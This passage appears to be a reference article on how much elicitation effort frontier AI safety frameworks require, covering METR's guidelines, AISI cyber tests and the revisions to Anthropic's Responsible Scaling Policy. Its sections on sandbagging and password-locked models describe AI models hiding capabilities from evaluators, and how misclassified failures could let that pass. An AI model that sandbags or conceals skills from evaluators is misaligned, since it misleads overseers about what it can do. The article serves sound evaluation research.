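# Elicitation effort requirements in frontier AI safety frameworks and evaluator guidelines

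## What elicitation is and why the effort matters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. Evaluators usually give the model a set of tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and record how many it completes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, keeps a private collection of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to exploit a security flaw to find a hidden piece of text. It also runs a practice network called The Last Ones, which AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

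An evaluation's result depends on how the evaluators set the model up. A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs software that runs its commands and returns the output, a way to track what it has already tried, and the chance to continue after a failure. Elicitation is the work evaluators do after training to bring out what a model can do. Elicitation effort is the staff time, skill, computation and model access they use to do this. With too little effort, a capable model gets a low score, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model is incapable or was poorly elicited.

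### Who tests, and what hangs on the result

Several AI developers have written frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their most advanced models and respond to the results. The core of a framework is usually a set of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a defined level of dangerous capability, the developer applies stronger safeguards or halts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. According to the report, the frameworks differ in how often they call for evaluations and in how large a safety margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. This margin has to cover both measurement errors and improvements that come after the test.

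Developers test their own models, and so do independent evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) and the security firm Irregular, and government institutes such as AISI. Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports, for instance, that Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of its model Mythos Preview to test. The pre-deployment window is the time between an evaluator's first access and the model's release, and any elicitation meant to inform the release decision has to fit inside it.

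### The forms of elicitation

AISI's list of techniques, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), runs from careful wording to groups of models that criticise one another's work. The main forms are these:

- Prompting changes the text that goes into the model, for example by placing a few solved problems ahead of the real one.
- Tools let the model act on the world outside its own text, as when evaluators connect it to a command line so that it can run the code it writes.
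- A scaffold is software around the model that lets it act over many steps, for example by passing each command's output back to the model and asking for the next command.
- Repeated attempts give the model several chances, as when evaluators run an exercise five times and count it as solved if any run succeeds.
- More computation per task means a higher limit on how long the model may work, for example 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) where the usual limit is 2.5 million.
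- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a small, specialised set of examples, such as worked solutions to hacking exercises.

A post-training enhancement is any improvement to a finished model's performance that does not require retraining it from scratch. Evaluators, or anyone else with access, can use any of the six forms to produce one.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure these improvements. Gains on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted them into training computation. They took a model's score with an enhancement, estimated how much computation it would take to train an unenhanced model to the same score, and divided that by the computation used to train the original model. The result was above 5 for most of the enhancements they surveyed and above 20 for some.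 Fine-tuning for these enhancements typically cost less than 1% of what the original training did. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and place little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 5 on one benchmark also does not mean that the model is better at everything, as it would tend to be after five times the training. The low cost is more troubling for a safety framework than the size of the gains, because very few organisations can train a frontier model but a great many can afford to improve one.

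METR (2024) measured the effect on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. The raw version of OpenAI's GPT-4 completed about 5% of them in a simple scaffold. OpenAI's own fine-tuning raised that to about 30% with the same scaffold. METR then added better tools, reworked the prompts and trained a second model to pick the best of eight candidate actions at every step. This raised the rate to 38%, but that last increase was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that a competently fine-tuned model is hard to improve dramatically, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

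The evidence from 2026 is less comforting, at least for some kinds of task. McFadyen and colleagues compared the token limits that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the larger limit added 11.9 percentage points on average. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath it added 11.7, although they used only 12 problems and the variation across models was almost as large as the gain itself. On a medical benchmark and a software benchmark it added almost nothing. Evaluators therefore cannot apply a standard correction for a low token limit to a new test.

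### Why a low score is only a lower bound

A model that breaks into the practice network has the capability, even if another team later fails to get the same result. A failed attempt shows only that the model did not get in with this scaffold, these prompts and this token limit, and it might still get in with someone else's setup.

Let *P(e)* be the model's performance under an elicitation effort *e*. The model's capability is the maximum of *P(e)* over every effort that anyone could apply. Evaluators try only one or a few efforts, so their highest score is a lower bound on capability and can be far below the maximum. The test by itself gives no upper bound.

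No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so evaluators who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, even for models capable of finishing. The exercises that take people longest also tend to need the most tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest tasks first, and those are often the ones relevant to a safety framework. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

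One partial remedy is to plot the score against the computation used. If the curve is still climbing when the test stops, AISI treats the final score only as a lower bound. A flat curve is better evidence, but it shows only that more computation with the same setup did not help. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a plateau can come from a time limit or from poor handling of the model's memory, and that a different scaffold might still do better.

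A model may also perform below its ability in a test. Experimenters have observed this behavior, called sandbagging. Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, deliberately reproduced the problem with models that imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Because the experimenter knows which skill is hidden, they can measure how well an elicitation method recovers it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully recovered the hidden skill. This method may be unreliable where no good demonstrations exist, for instance when the model is more skilled than any human who could write one. The most worrying capabilities could fall into this category.

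*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". Its example is a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a behaviour that researchers discovered only after the system's release.

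### Two shortfalls

A measured score can fall short in two ways, and documents on evaluation often run them together.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance that the evaluators obtained and the performance that a relevant actor could obtain from the same model today. The relevant actor is the person, group or state that a risk scenario assumes will misuse the model, with stated skills and resources. A state hacking unit may have better scaffolds than the evaluators and no need to limit token use. A lone amateur may have worse scaffolds, and a well-funded evaluation can leave no gap for that actor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which says that the resources used for elicitation should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The reviewers gave the framework 75% on that criterion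 and wanted to know what resources the developer assumed those actors had.

The expected later gain is the improvement anyone could make after the test, using scaffolds and techniques that nobody has yet. METR gave this as the reason for a safety margin in its example protocol. The improvement could come from the developer before its next evaluation, or from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they have stolen the model's weights (its numerical parameters).

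Evaluators can shrink the elicitation gap by trying harder, with more staff, longer runs or permission to fine-tune. They have to forecast the gains from later improvements, such as new scaffolds, because they cannot test what has not been built yet. The expected gain grows with the period the forecast covers. For an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can run and modify, that period has no end because the developer cannot withdraw the model. AISI separates the two in its protocol, treating elicitation as a way to model threat actors and, separately, as a possible tool for forecasting. METR's elicitation guidelines combine both in a single target, the capabilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement".

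Falling token prices somewhat narrow the gap between well-funded groups and much poorer ones, who may soon be able to afford a level of effort that only the well-funded can sustain this year. At 50 million tokens, an average run in AISI's cyber tests cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Evaluators spend a lot in total because they need to run many tasks several times each, but an attacker may need only one success.

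### The rule-out test

A developer that wants to say its model lacks a dangerous capability has to show that even the corrected score stays under the threshold:

**measured score + elicitation gap + expected later gain < capability threshold**

In a hypothetical example, a framework sets its threshold at 50% on a suite of hacking tasks, and the evaluators measure 30%. They estimate that a capable attacker could get 10 points more from the model now, and that better scaffolds will add another 15 points before the next evaluation. These 25 points would raise the score to 55%, so the developer cannot rule the capability out, even though the measured score was 20 points below the threshold.

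Small changes to the example show what each term does. All the figures in this table are invented too.

| Case | Measured | Gap | Later gain | Sum | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original estimate | 30 | 10 | 15 | 55 | No |
| The developer forgets the later gain | 30 | 10 | – | 40 | Yes, wrongly |
| More effort recovers all 10 points | 40 | 0 | 15 | 55 | No |
| More effort recovers only 3, and the evaluators judge that nothing is left | 33 | 0 | 15 | 48 | Yes |

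The last two rows show that elicitation effort replaces a guess about the gap with a measurement, which may help or hurt the developer's case. A developer that puts too little effort into elicitation should in principle have to assume a larger gap. A framework that doesn't require an estimate of the gap gives developers an incentive to put in less effort.

A sum of three numbers simplifies real cases. The terms can interact, since a better scaffold may be what lets a model use a larger token budget. Each term also has its own error. The 95% intervals around METR's 30% and 38%, for example, were about 6 points either way. The guess of 10 points may also be generous or far too small. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gap of 25 points from the token limit alone.

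The later gain is the hardest term to estimate. In METR's 2024 experiments, performance levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. AISI and Irregular found that frontier models released around November 2025 were still improving on cyber tasks at 100 times that budget. They could not say precisely how much of the change was due to the models and how much to the scaffolds.

Failing the rule-out test leaves the developer without enough evidence that the model is safe, but it does not show that the model is dangerous. Some frameworks treat this lack of evidence as reason enough to act. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

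### Overstating a capability

Evaluators can also overestimate a model's capability, in which case the measured score is no longer a safe lower bound. The model may recite solutions it saw during training, or a faulty scoring program may accept a wrong answer. METR's guidelines address both problems, but they also guard against evaluators who want to explain successes away. Under these guidelines, high performance alone is not enough to call a task memorised. Evaluators should alter a task and run it again only if the code has a clear bug or a new trial with human testers shows that the task is much easier than they thought.

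Generous test conditions can inflate a score less obviously. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit multiple answers and gave credit if any was correct. Counting only the first or last answer is arguably closer to real use, and doing so in runs without feedback lowered solve rates on most benchmarks. In half of the runs on their non-cyber benchmarks, the model was also told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with that information and 9.3 without it. Whether the higher figure is fair depends on the threat. A hacker finds out at once whether an exploit has worked, but someone following a model's advice on growing a pathogen may wait weeks for a result and may not be able to interpret it.

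## METR's guidelines for capability elicitation

In March 2024, METR published a collection of resources for testing whether an AI model could cause serious harm by acting on its own. The collection includes a suite of tasks, an example protocol for a complete evaluation, and guidelines for capability elicitation. METR designed the protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, a small budget compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

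In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to do some basic elicitation, examine why the model still fails, and give it credit for failures that a little more work would clearly fix. Evaluators therefore do not have to make every improvement that an attacker might. METR wants this credit given because someone who stole the model's weights could fine-tune it, and because users of a widely released model will try many more approaches than a test team can. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to hide a skill by training the model to fail the particular tasks in the evaluation.

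### The procedure

The evaluators use a development set and a test set of tasks. They can study the development set freely and use it to improve the prompts, the tools and the model's training. They hold back the test set for the final score, because a setup tuned on the test tasks could do well on them and badly on other tasks.

METR requires at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal over many steps. The scaffold must let the model reason in writing before it acts, run commands and see the output, and handle tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). METR supplies some baseline agents but expects developers to have significantly better ones. A team with several fine-tuned versions or scaffolds should use whichever scores highest. The model should be no worse than the previous generation at basic skills such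 as using tools correctly.

The evaluators then run the model on the development set and sort its failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | What marks it | Example | What evaluators do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and works on practically any task | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
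| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Patch it if they decided to do so beforehand, otherwise leave it as a failure |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |

The guidelines treat a refusal on ethical grounds as a spurious failure, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove it. A developer therefore can't cite a model's refusals as evidence that it lacks a capability.

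Spurious failures are harder to tell apart from real ones when the problem is the model's behaviour rather than a bug. According to METR, an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure, and the same mistake should recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, training can correct a model's habit of always assuming that a task is easy, but a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will take has a real weakness in judgement.

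Evaluators fix the most important causes of failure on the development set, run the tasks again and repeat. They can stop when they have fixed or patched every spurious failure and addressed all the major types of failure. If new types keep appearing as they fix the old ones, they can address the top five types instead of all the major ones.

This rule sets no minimum for staff time or compute. For a real failure, "addressed" means only that the evaluators made a good-faith attempt to fix it, so a team can try to teach the model a skill, fail, and still meet the rule. A weak team may finish sooner than a strong one because it will run out of ideas earlier.

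When evaluators run the agent on the test set, they record why it failed in every run that scored below the maximum. Someone outside the team can then check the transcripts to see whether each remaining failure is of a type the team was allowed to leave unfixed. METR's example protocol sets the token limit for each run to at least twice the cost of paying a human to do the same task. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, a 20-hour task would get at least $2,000 per run. The most expensive run in AISI's 50-million-token cyber tests cost less than $60.

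The evaluators also look for red flags, some of which concern single tasks. A model that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task may be facing ambiguous instructions or software that sometimes crashes. Others concern the whole evaluation:

- A low success rate on easy tasks may mean that the elicitation was poor.
- Occasional success on very hard tasks may mean that a lucky guess can pass them.
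- A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the team fitted its setup too closely to the development tasks.
- A score that drops significantly after the team excludes or reruns some runs is evidence of gaming, because corrections for spurious failures should not lower it.

The team checks the procedure by applying it to a known model, such as GPT-4, and comparing the score with the expected one. METR planned to publish the expected score after a full trial run, but the guidelines still don't include it.

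The final report ends with two declarations. In one, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that another team would be unlikely to beat their test score by much. This covers only known approaches that would predictably work. If another team tried 100 strategies and one produced a large gain within a week, the declaration would still have been honest. Even this limited declaration can be hard to make. In its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview, METR reported that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

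In the other declaration, the evaluators state that any safety margin they used is sufficient, meaning that their projection will not significantly underestimate the model's capabilities with more elicitation, scale or time. METR lets them choose the size of the margin. It adds that, ideally, someone would check both declarations afterwards by having another team try to improve the score and by comparing the projection with what the model later achieves.

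### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a team makes 50 test runs and the model succeeds in 20. Of the other 30, the team judges 8 to be spurious failures, 7 to be tradeoffs and 15 to be real failures.

| Treatment of failures | Successes counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Spurious failures count as successes | 28 of 50 | 56% |
| Evaluators patch the tradeoffs as well | 35 of 50 | 70% |

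METR's guidelines permit a score of either 56% or 70%, as long as the team decided how to treat tradeoffs while still working on the development set. With a capability threshold of 60%, that decision would determine whether the model passes. How the team sorts failures into real and spurious matters almost as much. If a reviewer moved 3 of the 15 real failures into the spurious group, the lower score would rise from 56% to 62%.

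The 56% also assumes that all 8 runs with spurious failures would otherwise have succeeded, but a run may fail again for another reason after the fix. When METR tested its categories on GPT-4o, it classed 78 of 152 failed runs as spurious, but patching one such mistake by hand made only 4 of 10 runs succeed. At roughly that rate, 3 of the 8 runs would succeed and the score would be 46%. A team that reruns its spurious failures may thus report a score 10 points lower than a team that counts them as successes, and both would be following the guidelines.

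The score is also subject to sampling error. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval around 28 successes in 50 runs is about 42% to 70%. When the interval includes the threshold, the protocol has the team either repeat all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for having stopped early, or treat the model as above the threshold. If the score stayed at 56%, the team would need about 590 runs to get the interval below the 60% threshold, even without the correction. It would also have to read the transcripts of about 350 runs, because 60% of runs fail before any fixes. METR concedes that its method is labour-intensive.

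### From a score to a safety margin

The example protocol has a way to turn success rates into a measure of danger. METR groups tasks by how long they take a human. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks of 4 to 16 minutes, and so on, with each level four times as long as the one before. The evaluators average the success rates within each level and add up the averages to get a total, *L*. The model's horizon in hours is then

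**H = 4^L / 60**

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in the first five levels and on none in the top two. Its *L* is 3.34 and its horizon is about 1.7 hours.

Because *L* is an exponent, a modest elicitation gap can have a large effect on the horizon. Increasing *L* by 0.5 doubles the horizon, and a model could gain that much by raising its success rate by 25 percentage points on each of two levels. For a model with a measured *L* of 2.7, this improvement would raise the horizon from about 42 minutes to about 84 minutes.

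That difference would cross the only threshold METR suggested, a horizon of one hour. METR believed that a model below this threshold was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in training. Above it, a developer would have to decide how much risk to tolerate, estimate how dangerous a given score is, and adjust the score for later elicitation. The adjustment depends on what the developer is deciding. For example, a developer about to publish a model's weights has to allow for any fine-tuning other people might do.

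METR offered its companion study as a rough guide to the size of this adjustment. In that study, GPT-4's score rose from 5% to 38%, mostly through OpenAI's fine-tuning. METR drew the tasks from 12 families and used none of those tasks to develop its agents. The simplest of its four scaffolds was a loop with a command line and Python. For the most advanced one, METR used 8,947 human ratings to train the model that picks the best action.

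In the study, OpenAI's 26-point gain from fine-tuning was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most advanced scaffold. Evaluators who test a raw model can therefore underestimate it by roughly a model generation. Two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, which suggests that it is easy to lower a score by accident.

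METR gave reasons why its estimates might be too high or too low. They might be too high because METR kept some task families only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed on some of their tasks, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompting raw GPT-4. The estimates might be too low because the tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI may have left more easy gains. METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public interface, and it suspected that full access to the weights would allow much stronger results. This is a serious limitation for a margin that has to cover stolen weights, because a thief would have full access to them.

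Davidson and colleagues use their own measure, the compute-equivalent gain, which converts improvements into training computation. They could often estimate only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, outscored the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20.

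| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training | Cost per use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
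| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions | About 0.31% | 1 |

The last figure is very large, but it applies to one narrow skill, and the same training brought no gain on many language benchmarks. METR's guidelines already require fine-tuning for instruction-following, so a team that follows them already has that gain in its score before it considers a margin. The other gains are harder to extrapolate from one model to the next. Step-by-step reasoning typically helps larger models more, and Davidson and colleagues did not know how the gains would change as models grew, or how much several enhancements could achieve together. They suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one that currently seems dangerous.

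Both studies are mainly of historical interest because they measured models from 2023 and earlier, and developers now routinely build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models.

### Scaffold gains in 2025 and 2026

METR's work soon produced a counterexample to its tentative view that a competently fine-tuned model is hard to improve dramatically. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (METR, 2025) tested how well models could speed up GPU kernels, the programs that do the core arithmetic in AI training and use. The benchmark's creators had obtained an average speedup of 1.05 times by taking the best results from several models. METR reached 1.81 times by taking the best results from three of the original models.

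METR attributes most of the difference to its scaffold and prompts. The scaffold ran eight attempts in parallel and started new ones from the most successful code so far, usually up to 300 per problem. METR found that results were still improving after 200 to 300 attempts. It spent up to $35, compared with about $1 in the original work, and the project took about four engineer-weeks. METR also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions, which nearly closed the gap with the newer o3-mini on 14 new tasks, though that is too few tasks to be strong evidence.

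A year later, METR got the opposite result on a different kind of work. METR (2026) tested whether its own general-purpose scaffolds led it to underrate models. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with about a 50% success rate. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and reads the result, and in Claude Code, the scaffold Anthropic optimised for its own models. It ran GPT-5 in Triframe, where copies of the model propose and rate possible actions, and in OpenAI's Codex.

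Neither commercial scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, gave a significant improvement. METR resampled its data many times to check how stable the comparison was. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

METR did not elicit the commercial scaffolds as thoroughly as its own guidelines would require. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further work to a user who did not exist. The 2024 guidelines describe a very similar mistake, acting like an assistant with a human present, as a spurious failure that evaluators should fix. METR thought a few small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might moderately improve the agents.

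Other comparisons found larger differences. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) varied the scaffold on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants that also supplied a quarter of the tasks in METR's 2024 study. Changing only the scaffold moved one Claude Opus model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold, although Starace had predicted in advance that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. These results come from one independent researcher and need to be replicated before anyone bases a safety margin on them.

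Published coding results offer some reassurance because the choice of scaffold affects scores less for newer models, but the effect has shrunk by less than the raw scores suggest. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores that range from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range is narrower partly because higher scores leave less room for improvement. Compared with the worst scaffold, the best one had about 30% fewer failures for Sonnet and about 16% fewer for the Opus models. The Opus range also mixes two versions of the model.

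METR advises picking the best scaffold, but this can still considerably underestimate what an attacker who needs only one success could achieve by trying several. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147, while at least one of the five solved 184. Some of the 37 extra problems were probably solved by luck, since five attempts with the same scaffold would also solve more problems than a single attempt.

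Luck is a particular problem in small comparisons. In one test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average score on 15 tasks by up to 0.267, equivalent to four tasks. Noise from a single trial was 0.133, or two tasks.

The importance of the scaffold also depends heavily on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly models rank under different scaffolds. On its scale, agreement between rankings ranged from 0.151 on web-browsing tasks to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the estimate for the browsing tasks is very imprecise. METR's guidelines let a team skip some of its scaffolds if it can justify doing so, for example by showing that the remaining ones did best on a relevant benchmark. However, in METR's preliminary measurements from the 2026 time-horizon work, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and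 GPT-5 with Triframe, so the best scaffold for one model may be a poor choice for another.

Recent models still benefit from instructions they could in principle have worked out themselves. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares two nearly identical prompts for a Codex-based agent in three environments. A small, general change improved performance beyond the environment that inspired it, though the agent used more tokens. Supplied procedures still gave an advantage with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By METR's criteria, a failure that disappears after such an easy, general change is close to spurious, and evaluators should not count it against the model's capability.

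METR's 2024 conclusion holds for its own long tasks, where a basic agent loop performs as well as a polished product, but it failed badly on GPU kernels. A team that has tried only one scaffold on a new kind of task has little basis for concluding that others couldn't do much better.

### Hidden capabilities

METR writes that an evaluation should ideally detect a model's full capabilities even if the model is disposed not to use them. To check this, METR suggests running the entire evaluation on a password-locked model of the kind Roger used and verifying that the lock does not change the final score. METR does not make this check a firm requirement.

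Roger's results suggest that the outcome would depend on how much fine-tuning the team does. A team that follows METR's advice and trains the model on solutions to its development tasks would have a fair chance of recovering any skill those tasks require.

The required minimum is much weaker, because it covers only general skills such as following instructions and using tools. Evaluators could also misclassify failures. A locked model that gives bad answers about virology looks like a model that knows little virology. An attentive person with no expertise could not spot the deception, so the evaluators would probably record a real failure. They would then have to make one good-faith attempt to address it on the development set, or none if it fell outside the top five types of failure.

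### Standing of the guidelines

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", based on its experience of which failures had been easy to fix. At the time, it had not carried out a full evaluation using this method, and it had no experimental evidence that spurious, real and tradeoff failures are natural groups or that they respond to elicitation as the guidelines assume. METR later used the categories in an exercise with GPT-4o, but it called that report informal and its own elicitation limited.

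METR has not published a revised version of the guidelines, and its list of research includes the guidelines, the protocol and the companion study but no replacement. It still labels the whole collection version 0.1 and describes the protocol as an early working draft. Its assessments of newer models have come to rely on a kind of evidence that the 2024 procedure did not provide for. The assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, drew partly on OpenAI's own assertions about elicitation.

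## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can stop once they have dealt with the failures that are easy to fix, however little computation that takes. Anthropic originally set a fixed amount of computation instead, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework published in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a history of the policy, Anthropic promised in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic set two numerical rules for the tests behind that promise and has since dropped both. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the main steps.

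| Version | Elicitation effort | Allowance for later gains | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | 1% of compute | A 6× buffer | Three months |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Match the expected efforts of potential adversaries | Informal estimates | A 4× scale-up, or six months of post-training enhancements |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | "Significant effort" in investigating the case for risk | None specified | A Risk Report every three to six months |

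### The 1% and 6× rules

The 1% rule set how much effort Anthropic had to put into elicitation, measured as a share of compute. The 6× rule set a safety margin by requiring the current model to be at least a sixfold scale-up away from the capability threshold.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 arithmetic operations and takes the 1% as a share of that, which gives an elicitation budget of 10^24 operations. If the model needs about 10^12 operations per token, this is enough for a trillion tokens, or 20,000 runs at the 50-million-token limit in AISI's cyber tests. That is a generous amount of computation, but a share of compute does not measure staff time or skill. METR's large gain on GPU kernels, for example, took about four engineer-weeks of work.

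Anthropic measures scale in effective compute, which multiplies growth in computation by growth in algorithmic efficiency. For the hypothetical model, evaluators would have to show that a successor with twice the computation and algorithms three times as efficient would still fall short of the threshold. They would have to forecast this because the successor would not exist yet.

A 6× buffer runs out sooner when progress is faster. In an example in version 3.4, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year of doubled progress. Developers would use up the buffer in about ten months at the normal rate and about five months at the faster one.

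Post-training enhancements could use up the buffer sooner. Davidson and colleagues' survey includes gains well above 6x on some benchmarks, so someone with a stolen model could get past the buffer on those benchmarks without training a model from scratch. The survey also lends some support to the 1% figure, since fine-tuning for these enhancements typically cost less than that.

Anthropic did not fully keep to its own rules. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists the lapses it found in October 2024, after a year of using version 1.0. Three of them concern elicitation or the buffer:

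- Staff finished the latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, because they used the time to refine their elicitation.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or sampling several answers and keeping the best.
- In one domain, staff had not explicitly designed the evaluations to establish the 6× buffer, and relied on observations and rough predictions instead.

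Anthropic concluded that all of these posed minimal risk. The three-day delay looks harmless, but the missing techniques are harder to dismiss. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain from each technique exceeded the whole buffer on some benchmarks, although their figures come from older models and may not apply to Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic defended omitting the numerical buffer by saying that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, but Anthropic has not restored the buffer.

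### Matching the adversary

In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the 1% compute requirement with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries. This is a better target in principle because it addresses the elicitation gap directly, whereas a fixed share of compute may be far more than a lone amateur could use and far less than a state could.

The standard requires things that a compute budget would not. To match a thief who has the weights, evaluators have to test a version of the model without the safety training, or remove the training's effects themselves. They also need scaffolds and prompts as good as the thief's. How demanding the requirement is depends on the skills and budget that evaluators assume the adversary has.

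Anthropic replaced the 6× buffer with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the model's performance on the same tasks. These estimates correspond to the expected later gain in the rule-out test, but Anthropic set no minimum size for that gain. Anthropic also stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each capability threshold, which put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to call the model safe.

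Anthropic lengthened the testing interval at the same time. The policy now required a comprehensive assessment after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, up from three months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and it wanted to avoid rushed elicitation.

A longer interval between tests requires a larger safety margin, because the margin has to cover more later gains. In the earlier hypothetical example, the model would fail with half-yearly tests because the sum was 55% against a threshold of 50%, and later gains made up 15 points of it. If those 15 points build up evenly over six months, a three-month interval needs only 7.5, so the sum falls to 47.5% and the model would pass. Better elicitation in the extra time helps the developer's case only if it shows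 that the gap was smaller than the evaluators had assumed.

### Numbers against judgement

Anthropic said it dropped the numbers because specific methods may go out of date as research advances, and because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be.

The first reason is a strong one for some kinds of numbers. For example, a token limit based on METR's 2024 experiments would have been far too low for the cyber tasks that AISI and Irregular ran on models from late 2025. But a percentage of compute goes out of date more slowly because it grows with the model.

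The second reason is true but does not obviously support the change. Uncertainty about the right buffer is normally a reason for a wider one, and Anthropic could have kept 6× as a minimum while it worked on a better estimate. But its evaluators would still have been unable to say with confidence whether a model met the 6× margin, a difficulty Anthropic had already reported.

The main objection to the new wording, "significant effort", is that it gives an auditor nothing to compare Anthropic's records with. An auditor with access to those records could check whether staff had used 1% of compute, just as Anthropic could tell that it was three days late. The adversary standard is also auditable if the company writes down the skills and budget it assumes. This matters because Anthropic commits in version 3.4 to a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments.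 The review covers procedure, not outcomes, and the policy sets out hardly any procedure for elicitation.

However, a team could meet the 1% rule by running a bad scaffold 20,000 times. Keeping a record of why runs failed, as in METR's guidelines, could avoid this problem because outsiders can check the record. Anthropic could have replaced its numbers with such a record.

### The 2026 rewrite

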